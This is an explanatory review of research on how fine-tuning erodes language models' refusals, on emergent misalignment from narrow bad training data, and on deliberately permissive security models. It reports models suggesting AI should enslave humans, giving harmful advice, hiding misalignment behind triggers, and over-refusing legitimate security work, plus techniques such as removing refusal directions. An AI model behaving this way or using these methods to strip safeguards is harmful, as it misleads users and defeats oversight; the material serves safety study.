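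There is much less evidence of refusals weakening by accident in large models whose training researchers can fully observe. The largest open-weight model that Fraser and colleagues' review mentions in connection with ordinary data has 13 billion weights. Results for small models are a poor guide to larger ones. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a range of fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that the effects depended heavily on the model and did not rise or fall steadily with its size. They also confirmed that ordinary examples alone can weaken an aligned model's safety.

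The closest evidence on how ordinary data affects reasoning models is a study, cited by Fraser and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on worked reasoning increased safety and privacy risks even more than other fine-tuning did. That study was about teaching a model to reason, so it does not show what will happen when a developer trains a finished reasoning model on, say, legal documents.

Guo and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the most advanced models lose refusals as easily as the ones they tested. Outside researchers can't test this on OpenAI's newest models because the company has not made them available for fine-tuning. They could test the largest open-weight models, but full fine-tuning of a model with hundreds of billions of weights costs far more than the experiments that produced most of the current evidence.

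## Why are refusals lost so easily?

A model can stop refusing harmful requests even though it still represents them internally as harmful. Whether it refuses depends heavily on whether it gives a higher probability to starting its response with a refusal or with compliance, and a modest change in those probabilities can reverse the result. Researchers disagree about why ordinary training changes them so easily.

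Suppose a model has only two ways to start its answer to a harmful request, "I can't" and "Sure". It gives "I can't" a raw score of 10 and "Sure" a score of 7. The difference, 3, is the refusal margin, and it sets the probability of refusing:

probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

With a margin of 3, the model refuses about 95% of the time. If fine-tuning leaves "I can't" at 10 but raises "Sure" from 7 to 11, the margin falls to -1 and the model refuses only about 27% of the time.

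| Refusal margin | Probability of refusing |
|---|---|
| 8 | 99.97% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 95% |
| 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 27% |

Models with margins of 5 and 8 would look almost equally safe in a test, because both refuse more than 99% of the time. If fine-tuning lowered both margins by 4, the first model would refuse 73% of the time and the second 98%. A low rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning is therefore a poor guide to how much training a model's refusals can withstand.

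### The first few words

Safety training mostly changes how a model starts its answers, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The researchers also compared the chat model's next-token probabilities with its base model's along the text of harmful answers. The KL divergence between the two was much larger over the first few tokens than later on.

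In the same study, a base model became nearly as safe as an aligned one when its answer had to begin with a refusal. Starting with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the base Llama-2's harmful-answer rate from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that text opening with an apology seldom goes on to give the requested help.

Safety training does little to teach a model more than the first few words of a refusal. The example refusals that people write refuse from the start, so they don't show a model how to stop partway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never receives a penalty for what it would have written after a different opening.

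The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it begins with a compliant opening, multiplied by the probability that it then continues with the rest of the answer. If these are 1% and 90%, the model gives the harmful answer 0.9% of the time. If fine-tuning raises the probability of a compliant opening to 80% and changes nothing else, the model gives the harmful answer 72% of the time.

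Fine-tuning changes the opening of a model's answer most. Training Llama-2 on 100 harmful examples raised its harmful-answer rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and the probabilities of the first tokens shifted more than those of later tokens.

Ordinary data can have a similar effect by accident. An aligned model is likely to open a helpful answer with something like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but the examples in a dataset of summaries or database queries have no such opening. This mismatch causes a large penalty on the opening tokens, so the first training steps sharply change the model's predictions for them. In a run of more than 600 steps on dialogue summaries, the harmful-answer rate reached 25.5%, and it was already 22.1% after ten steps.

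To test this explanation, the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could move the probabilities of the first five tokens. Separately, they made the first ten training steps smaller. The table shows how often Llama-2 gave harmful answers afterwards.

| Training method | 100 harmful examples | Dialogue summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.9% | 23.4% |
| Smaller early steps only | 89.4% | 3.8% |
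| Protected opening only | 29.1% | 23.1% |
| Both | 4.6% | 3.2% |

With harmful data, protecting the opening words made a large difference, while smaller early training steps made none on their own. With summaries, the reverse was true. On database queries, either measure was enough. The summary result fits Kim and colleagues' argument about careless training settings at least as well as a theory about opening words. But Qi, Panda and colleagues note that their limit on changes to the opening only takes effect once the probabilities have begun to change, so large first steps can weaken refusals before then.

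Refusals that depend mainly on the opening words of an answer are easy to lose, but this can't fully explain why fine-tuning removes them. Researchers trained a copy of Llama-2 to return to refusing even after the start of a harmful answer. Given the first 20 tokens of one, the copy went on to produce harmful content 3.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for the original. After further training on dialogue summaries, the copy's harmful-answer rate was only 2.1%. But training it on 100 harmful examples still raised the rate to 55.2%.

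Shallow refusals can also be avoided. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that presenting preference data in a different order suppressed unsafe tokens nearly three times as strongly between positions 20 and 100 of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful answer gets longer, though the signal was clear only when researchers inserted the markers that normally open the model's turn. The model may therefore keep detecting the harm as it writes, without acting on it.

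This explanation may also fit newer models less well. A model trained to give safe completions can begin with general guidance or a lawful alternative, so its safety depends less on opening with a stock apology.

### Directions in the activations

As a model processes a request, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list. Activations can match the pattern strongly or weakly, much as a journey can take someone far north or only a little.

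In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They found that refusals in each model depended on a single direction in its internal activations. Removing this direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests but left most of their other abilities intact. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too. For example, a Gemma model declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be harmful.

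If many refusals rely on one pattern, a single change can weaken them all. This could explain why training on ten harmful examples affects requests on subjects the examples don't cover. But Arditi and colleagues intervened on the models directly instead of fine-tuning them. Their result shows one way refusals can fail, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning makes them fail that way.

Models also have more than one refusal direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime and hate speech, requests that lack information, and tasks the model can't do. Each kind had its own direction. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to 0.

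Yet strengthening any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how they refused, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details. Without the safety direction, most refusals of harmful requests disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were unclear or beyond their abilities.

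So the original claim is too simple to explain all refusals, but it holds up fairly well for harmful requests. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that can each control refusal. This makes the phrase "the refusal direction" misleading, but fine-tuning could still weaken many refusals at once if these directions act through a shared mechanism.

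*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

### When the refusal signal survives

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to produce this combination. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama-3.1 model on about 10,000 extra safety examples, then examined it before and after fine-tuning it on 100 ordinary examples. They converted the activations after each layer into token scores, as if the model had to choose the first token of its answer at that layer. They calculated the refusal margin as the highest score among a set of refusing tokens minus the highest score among a set of complying tokens.

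Before fine-tuning, the refusal score grew through the late layers and ended above the compliance score. Afterwards, it still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the refusal score never exceeded it. Similarly, in the invented example at the start of this section, "I can't" kept its score of 10, but an alternative scored 11.

To find out which layers were responsible, the team copied activations from the original model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. They measured how much of the lost margin came back:

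share restored = (margin after copying − fine-tuned margin) / (original margin − fine-tuned margin)

Copying the final layer's state from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the margin lost in fine-tuning. For comparison, if fine-tuning had lowered the margin from 3 to −1, a copy that raised it to 1 would restore half of the loss. Copying the state from the fine-tuned model into the original made the original's margin negative.

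The 96.9% is less informative than it looks because the model only has to convert the final layer's activations into token scores, so copying them was almost bound to restore the original answer. The results from earlier layers are better evidence. If fine-tuning had damaged only the first half of the network, copying the original model's activations from the middle should have restored the answer. This restored less of the margin than copying the final layer's activations did, which suggests that the later layers had changed too. However, the team copied activations at only one position in the text, so the smaller effect could also be due to later layers drawing on altered information from the rest of the prompt.

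Guo and colleagues found further, though weak, evidence that the fine-tuned model kept what it needed to refuse. When they made its answers begin with a refusal, its harmful-answer rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%, but a similar opening also worked on the base Llama-2, which had no safety training to preserve. The return of refusals after a few new safety examples doesn't prove that the old refusals survived either, because *LIMA* taught a base model to refuse some requests with only 13 examples.

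The refusal signal may not survive deliberate attempts to remove it. *RefusalGuard* tracked a Llama-3.1 model during training on ten harmful examples. The activations produced by harmful requests matched the original refusal directions less and less, and the directions also shifted. Harmful data may damage the refusal signal, whereas ordinary data may outweigh it. The two experiments used different measurements as well as different data, so this contrast is only a possibility.

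### Which examples do the damage?

Some ordinary examples weaken refusals much more than others. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, explain this by looking at how each example pulls on the weights. If g is the pull of an ordinary example and h is the pull of a harmful one, a training step on the ordinary example changes the penalty on the harmful answer by about

−η × (g · h)

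Here η is the learning rate, and g · h multiplies the two pulls weight by weight and adds up the results. When g · h is positive, training on the ordinary example also makes the harmful answer more likely.

The team used such comparisons to rank the examples in Alpaca by how dangerous they were likely to be. Fine-tuning Llama-2 on the top 100 raised its rate of harmful answers from zero to 66.5%, about the same as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples (65.8%) and far more than on 100 random ones (13.0%). Many of the most damaging examples were lists or maths problems, which few people would think to remove.

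The ranking worked properly only when the researchers compared each ordinary example with refusals as well as with harmful answers.

| What the ranking compared examples with | Rate after the 100 "most dangerous" | Rate after the 100 "safest" |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 46.6% | 53.1% |
| Harmful answers and refusals | 66.5% | 3.8% |

The second row is strong evidence that conflict with safety training matters. The evidence was less clear on Dolly, where the "safest" examples produced a rate of 17.5%, compared with 8.2% for random ones. Guan and colleagues (2025) also found that unusual examples in ordinary data can severely weaken refusals.

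But Guo and colleagues' Llama-3.1 models answered more than half of harmful requests even after fine-tuning on the least conflicting Alpaca examples. The team selected these examples once with a ranking based on He and colleagues' method and once with Guan and colleagues' ranking. They concluded that conflict worsens the loss of refusals but isn't necessary for it.

That conclusion may go too far. For the first ranking, Guo and colleagues describe comparing the examples only with harmful data. An earlier study by He and colleagues found that this kind of ranking fails, as the supposedly safest examples produced almost the same rate, 53.1%. Including refusals in the comparison cut the rate to 3.8%. The results with Guan and colleagues' ranking are harder to dismiss, but they could also mean that this ranking is poor at finding safe examples.

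Hsiung and colleagues (2025) compared whole datasets and linked the loss of refusals to similarity between the fine-tuning data and the original safety data. The mechanism could resemble the interference that Kaplan and colleagues found between similar place names, where training a model on one disrupted what it had already learned about the other.

Similarity seems to be an unreliable guide, though. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite work by Hsiung's team as evidence that obvious measures of a task are poor predictors of its effect on safety. In Springer and Lee's own tests, full fine-tuning on 100 school maths problems raised a small Qwen3 model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 out of 5, but a small Llama model's only from 1.11 to 1.38. The two models' developers may have used different safety data, so this difference doesn't refute Hsiung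 and colleagues, but it does show that a dataset's risk depends on the model.

A training example can be similar to the safety data in subject but push the weights in the opposite direction. In He and colleagues' experiment, the examples that did the least damage were those whose effect on the weights was most like that of refusals and least like that of harmful answers.

### The geometry of the weights

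Springer and colleagues explain the loss by the shape of the penalty around the aligned model's weights. (Their directions are ways of changing the weights, unlike the activation patterns that Arditi and colleagues studied.) For a small change, the lost safety is roughly

½ × (λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …)

Each d is how far the weights move in one direction, and each λ is the curvature, which measures how sharply safety falls in that direction. Moving by 0.1 lowers safety by 0.5 where λ is 100, but by only 0.00005 where λ is 0.01.

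Springer and colleagues found that a few directions accounted for most of the curvature in small Qwen and Llama models. A random change to billions of weights would hardly move them in those sensitive directions, but training isn't random. As the weights change, the pull of the new task changes too, and the researchers argue that this can bend the path of training towards the sensitive directions even if it avoided them at first.

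If the paper's assumptions hold, early movement in the sensitive directions grows at least in proportion to t², where t is training time. The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows with t⁴. Doubling the training time would then multiply that loss by 16, which could make a smooth decline look like a sudden collapse.

The team tested only part of this theory, by calculating how far each fine-tuned model had moved in the sensitive directions. After full fine-tuning, models trained on bad medical advice or risky financial advice had generally moved further than models trained on ordinary data. But the measure did not single out the Alpaca examples chosen for their danger, and it did not track harmfulness under LoRA. The team did not measure the bending because that would have taken too much computation.

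They call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under their conditions, but those conditions evidently don't always apply. After LoRA training on dialogue summaries or school maths, their Llama model had a harmfulness score of 1.10, no worse than its 1.11 before training.

Guo and colleagues also found that the curvature for safety was concentrated in a few directions. The leading direction accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured, compared with 27% for science questions. But their extra safety training had reduced the curvature about 100-fold across most layers, which counts against the theory that refusals are easily lost because curvature is sharp in the aligned model. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the curvature in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science questions. They argue that this leaves refusals exposed to small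 changes in the weights.

The rise in curvature could instead be a result of the lost refusals. The team estimated curvature from the pull of refusal examples taken from the extra safety training set. A model that already gives those refusals with high probability has little left to learn from them, so their pull is weak and the curvature looks small. Once fine-tuning makes the refusals less likely, the pull grows again, so the measured curvature would rise no matter what had weakened the refusals.

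Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether any directions in the weights belong to safety alone. In five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion weights, they identified the main directions in which safety training had moved the weights. Later changes in these directions had unusually large effects, but this was true of maths training as well as harmful training.

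In one test, the team trained a Qwen model on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay in half of these directions.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths accuracy | Harmfulness score, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74% | 1.30 |
| After training | 81% | 1.96 |
| After removing part of the change | 75% | 1.60 |

The removal undid about half of the increase in harmfulness but nearly all the improvement in maths. If safety had its own directions in the weights, harmful training and safety training should also have moved the weights along similar directions, because one weakens refusals and the other strengthens them. But in the developers' own aligned models, the directions of harmful training overlapped most with those of maths training.

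This is consistent with the finding about refusal directions in activations. Ponkshe and colleagues point out that a direction can control refusals in one finished model without being exclusive to safety or staying the same during further training. Their study covers only linear directions, so safety could still have a separate, nonlinear structure.

A simpler alternative to Springer and colleagues' theory is that maths and refusals depend on the same sensitive directions. Ordinary training could then disturb refusals from the first step, without its path having to bend.

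### Which explanations fit together?

The explanations based on opening words, activation directions and the refusal margin are compatible, because they describe different stages of the same process. Activations affect the scores for refusing and complying, the scores determine the opening, and the opening strongly influences the rest of the answer. Fine-tuning could disturb more than one of these stages.

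Conflicting examples and curvature can both contribute to the loss of refusals. Springer and colleagues allow for data that pulls the weights in sensitive directions from the start, and propose that curvature bends the weights' path toward those directions when the data doesn't. Early in training, doubling the training time should multiply the lost safety by about 4 if there is a direct pull, and by about 16 if there is only bending. Frequent measurements during the first training steps could distinguish the two cases. They would need to record the probability of refusals, because the rate of harmful answers might stay near zero until refusals were only slightly more likely than harmful answers.

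The dispute over conflicting examples needs a simpler experiment, such as repeating Guo and colleagues' test with a ranking that includes refusals. If fine-tuning on the least conflicting examples then leaves Llama-3.1 with a harmful-answer rate of around 4%, conflict probably causes most of the loss of refusals. If the rate stays above 50%, something more general about the training must be responsible. Hsiung and colleagues' explanation would be easiest to check on a model such as Olmo 3, whose developer has published its safety data.

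Researchers would need to compare two copies of the same model to find out whether the refusal signal survives fine-tuning. They would train one copy on ordinary data and the other on harmful data until both answered the same share of harmful requests, then take the same measurements on each. If ordinary data only outweighs the signal while harmful data damages it, refusals lost by accident should be easier to restore than refusals removed deliberately.

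## Can narrow training change more than refusals?

Training a model on one kind of bad answer can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In these studies, a misaligned answer typically expresses hostility to people or recommends something harmful or illegal. Several teams have reproduced the effect, but its size depends heavily on the model, the training data and the test questions.

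### The insecure-code experiment

Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the user asked for ordinary help and the assistant gave code with security holes it didn't mention. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the paper, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the fine-tuned one did so more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, versus 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it sometimes suggested that AI should enslave humans. The team also found the effect in other models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model.

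Two control experiments help to explain the cause. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe them as follows.

| Training data | What the user asks for | What the assistant writes | Broad misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code, without a warning | Yes |
| Secure | The same coding help | Secure code | No |
| Legitimate purpose | Insecure code, for a stated reason such as teaching | The same insecure code | No |

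The first and third datasets contain the same answers, so the code alone can't explain the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied intention matters. Giving flawed code to a teacher who asks for it can be innocent, but hiding security holes in a program for an unsuspecting user looks malicious.

Later work found some misalignment in the third control. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the legitimate-purpose data and found almost no misalignment on the usual questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the training prompts, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4.1 trained on secure code stayed near zero on both sets of questions, and GPT-4o trained on the legitimate-purpose data reached only 0.3%. Stating a good reason therefore greatly reduces the effect but may not remove it in every model.

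### How it differs from losing refusals

A model that has lost its refusals complies with harmful requests, whereas an emergently misaligned model can give harmful views or advice in response to harmless questions. For example, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money.

Misaligned answers to harmless questions and weakened refusals can occur separately. In a talk titled *Emergent Misalignment*, one of Betley's co-authors said that the model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a 14-billion-weight Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The model gave misaligned answers to harmless questions, but its results on StrongReject, a set of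 harmful requests, did not change strongly.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this more directly in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, using a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7% on their misalignment test because of a few narrow problems rather than broad misbehavior. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, to about the same degree as ordinary GPT-4o given the same fine-tuning. Since the model had no trained refusals, losing them can't explain the change.

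Still, the same training can cause both problems. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and included requests for dangerous content among their tests. Some models gave harmful answers to these requests far more often after training on bad answers about other subjects. Training on the same prompts with good answers had almost no such effect. The rate of harmful answers on a refusal test therefore can't show on its own whether a model has emergent misalignment.

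A forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues instead that training had damaged the controls that normally restrain a model's answers. In its replication, the insecure-code model's answers seemed more human than GPT-4o's, and the post notes that Betley's models had also become less coherent. The damaged controls could include more than refusals, so Wang and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle which interpretation is right.

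If training only removed the model's restraints, we might expect its answers to resemble the base model's. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared the two in Qwen models in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. Questions that drew harmful answers from the base model tended to draw them from the misaligned model too, but the correlation was only about 0.3, and the overall scores usually differed on the two larger sets of questions. What the model learned in pretraining seems to affect its answers, but the fine-tuning data affects them too.

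### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues' explanation is that bad training data strengthens a character the model already knows how to imitate. Their method breaks a model's activations into millions of features, each with its own direction. They looked for the features behind the change in GPT-4o:

1. They measured how active each feature was on the test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code.
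2. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most.
3. They strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused misalignment, and weakened the most promising ones in the fine-tuned models to see whether that removed it.
4. They examined the kinds of text that activated the ten most influential features.

The strongest feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Several others responded to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice.

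A model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining because web text is full of them. When fine-tuning rewards bad car advice, the model can score better by writing more like a character who would give it. That character would also give bad advice about money and medicine, so the bad advice spreads to other subjects.

Several findings support this explanation. Activity in the toxic-persona feature separated every misaligned model the team examined from every aligned one. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for bad answers. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on another persona, such as a "bad boy". A reward only scores an answer and doesn't describe a persona, so the model had probably learned the persona earlier.

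Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in aligned models raised their misalignment rates to up to 62%, and changing features in misaligned models brought their rates back to nearly normal. The team also searched a million web documents for text linked to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

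The toxic persona feature can't account for all of the misalignment, though. Strengthening it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did reduce accuracy. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to express a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. These experiments show that the features can cause misalignment, but training may also change the model in other ways.

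### Can a little good data reverse it?

Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 secure examples cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead cut the score to 0.5%, even though the subject was different. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels by the end of training. The model retrained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

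Later work suggests that a quick repair can be misleading. Rao and colleagues' Qwen model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of sound financial advice, and it then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. This finding comes from one model and one main dataset, so it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' result. Still, anyone testing a repair should check whether the good examples also differ superficially from the bad ones.

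Misalignment can also remain when it no longer shows up in answers to the usual questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary, helpful chat examples. It then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they asked for answers formatted like code, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the misalignment. GPT-4o trained on a mixture containing 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time under ordinary conditions, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers like code. In another test, a fifth of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model never gave a misaligned answer to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but it did 8.7% of the time when the remark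 was about a fishing trip instead.

### Models that also process images

*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, February 2026) extended the finding to a model that takes pictures as well as text. The researchers fine-tuned the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on racially stereotyped answers to questions about photographs of faces. Then they tested it on unrelated questions, 250 with pictures and 150 without. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for severity, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each question. The figures below are average severity scores, not the share of misaligned answers.

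| Model | Questions with pictures | Text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| After training a large LoRA correction | 70.71 | 41.19 |
| After training a small LoRA correction | 39.12 | 1.19 |

Before training, the model scored 1.37 on the questions with pictures. Gulati and Raval conclude that text-only tests can seriously underestimate the damage. The result for the small correction is a good reason to include pictures in the tests, because a tester who saw only the text-only score would have thought almost nothing was wrong.

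The reason for the gap is less clear. The two tests asked different questions, and every training example included a picture, so the questions with pictures were more like the training data. Dubiński and colleagues found that such resemblance can trigger misalignment in text models too. The result therefore doesn't prove that models are generally easier to misalign through images.

Further training on about 2,000 safe examples from a different subject reduced the misalignment score from 70.71 to 40.79. Adjusting the activations while the model answered reduced it to 50.36. Both methods left far more misalignment than Wang and colleagues reported after about 120 examples, but the models, data and scoring differed.

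Gulati and Raval also report that making just 10% of the training data harmful raised the score to 39.12. They report the same score and margin of error for the small correction trained entirely on harmful data. One of the two figures may be a mistake, so the 10% result needs confirmation.

### How common is the effect?

The original 20% came from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they produced interesting answers. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the team had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o with a much larger set of tests. But of 12 open-weight models trained on insecure code, only two, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both training runs.

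Bad advice seems to be a stronger trigger. Reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on it, although some of their test questions were about safety and harm, which are close to the training subject. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts outside the training subjects. Models gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after training on bad medical advice, 34.5% after bad financial advice and 27.3% after bad sports advice, so the effect extends beyond eight well-chosen questions.

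Domingues and colleagues measured how far each kind of bad behaviour had moved towards its maximum:

shift = (rate after training − rate before training) / (1 − rate before training)

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% gives a shift of 0.5. The average shift across eight kinds of behaviour and all 13 datasets was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect a loss of ability, because its scores on ordinary tests fell by 6.7 points. Qwen's apparent resistance may be due to its unusual design, which kept the LoRA correction from reaching much of the network.

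Size made no clear difference among these eight models, but the largest had 70 billion weights, so the study couldn't test whether the effects of narrow training become more consistent above 200 billion. Ministral's result shows that some kinds of data can badly affect a much smaller model. Insecure code produced an average rate of 0.00 across the models on Betley's eight questions, but discrimination increased on the more detailed tests.

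The scoring method also changes the rate. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and cut-offs and got rates from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also trained a Llama model on harmless but odd data. 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. A rate of about 5% may therefore reflect unusual training data more than bad intentions. Domingues and colleagues note from earlier work that the format of the question also affects the rate.

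These doubts weaken any claim that a particular dataset will misalign a given share of a model's answers, but they don't explain the largest effects, because the matched controls with good answers showed almost no change.

### What this means for flawed training data

A few mistakes in a large dataset probably won't make a customer-service model broadly misaligned. Most of these experiments used only bad data. When Wang and colleagues varied the share of bad examples in a set of 6,000, mild misalignment appeared at 75% for insecure code but at only 25% for subtly wrong health advice. The toxic-persona feature was already more active at 5%, where their tests found no misaligned answers, so a small share of bad data can affect a model in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

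A developer should check whether the answers in the training data are correct, as well as whether they are offensive. In Wang and colleagues' tests, subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a filter for toxic language would probably miss subtle errors. Data written by people can also cause misalignment. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers from a chemistry forum and found broad misalignment even with the most popular answers, though the most downvoted ones caused more.

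Some projects need bad examples, such as insecure code for a security course. Stating that purpose in the training prompts is safer than presenting the code as normal help, although results from GPT-4.1 show that this doesn't guarantee safety.

A refusal benchmark isn't enough to test the tuned model. Developers should also ask it harmless, open-ended questions about money, health and other people, including some in the same format as the training data, and compare its answers with the original model's. If the tuned model gives harmful advice in response, correcting the data and retraining from the original model is safer than adding a few good examples and assuming they fixed the problem.

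## Why are some models deliberately trained to refuse less?

Some legitimate work is hard to tell apart from misuse. A security tester may have to break into a server to find out whether an attacker could, and a model that refuses to help the attacker will usually refuse the tester too. AI companies therefore offer less restrictive models to vetted customers. They also build less restrictive models for their own safety tests. Other people alter open-weight models to refuse less and publish the altered versions for anyone to download.

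### Work that refusals block

The best-documented complaints about refusals come from computer security. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models. Shao (2026) explains in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that researchers test a server's defences with the same methods attackers use, so restrictions aimed at attackers can also block researchers.

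Safe-completion training, which teaches a model to offer general guidance instead of refusing outright, doesn't solve this problem. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard GPT-5.5 declined to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw and instead offered a program that checks for affected versions. An administrator might find that program useful, but a tester who has to prove that a repair works needs the demonstration.

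Doctors and lawyers can run into the same difficulty. A toxicologist may ask what dose of a drug is lethal, and a defence lawyer may want a summary of graphic evidence. The model receives only the text of the request and has no reliable way to check who wrote it.

Filters can also hinder people whose work is unrelated to the forbidden subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stricter filters. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's own figures, the cybersecurity filters lowered Fable 5.1's score on non-cybersecurity tasks in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench.

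### Official permissive models

One of the earlier official examples is Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic announced in June 2025 for US national security agencies that work in classified settings. A general model may treat a classified document as a leak even when the user has clearance. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) states that these models refuse less when they handle classified information and went through the same safety testing as other Claude models. Anthropic published no refusal rates with the announcement, so the size of the change is unknown.

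In April 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often and to do more of it, such as analysing a compiled program without its source code.

The next model, the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, came in May. OpenAI wrote that it was "primarily trained to be more permissive on security-related tasks", and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. In June, the company released an update that it called both more permissive and more capable. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that the update scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8% for GPT-5.5. Some of that gap could reflect fewer refusals, because a model that attempts more tasks can score higher without being more skilled.

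GPT-5.6-Cyber followed in August, along with the most useful measurement so far. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four versions completed requests for advanced work, such as getting past a login or gaining higher privileges on a machine.

| Version | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with standard filters | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without those filters | 2.0% |
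| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

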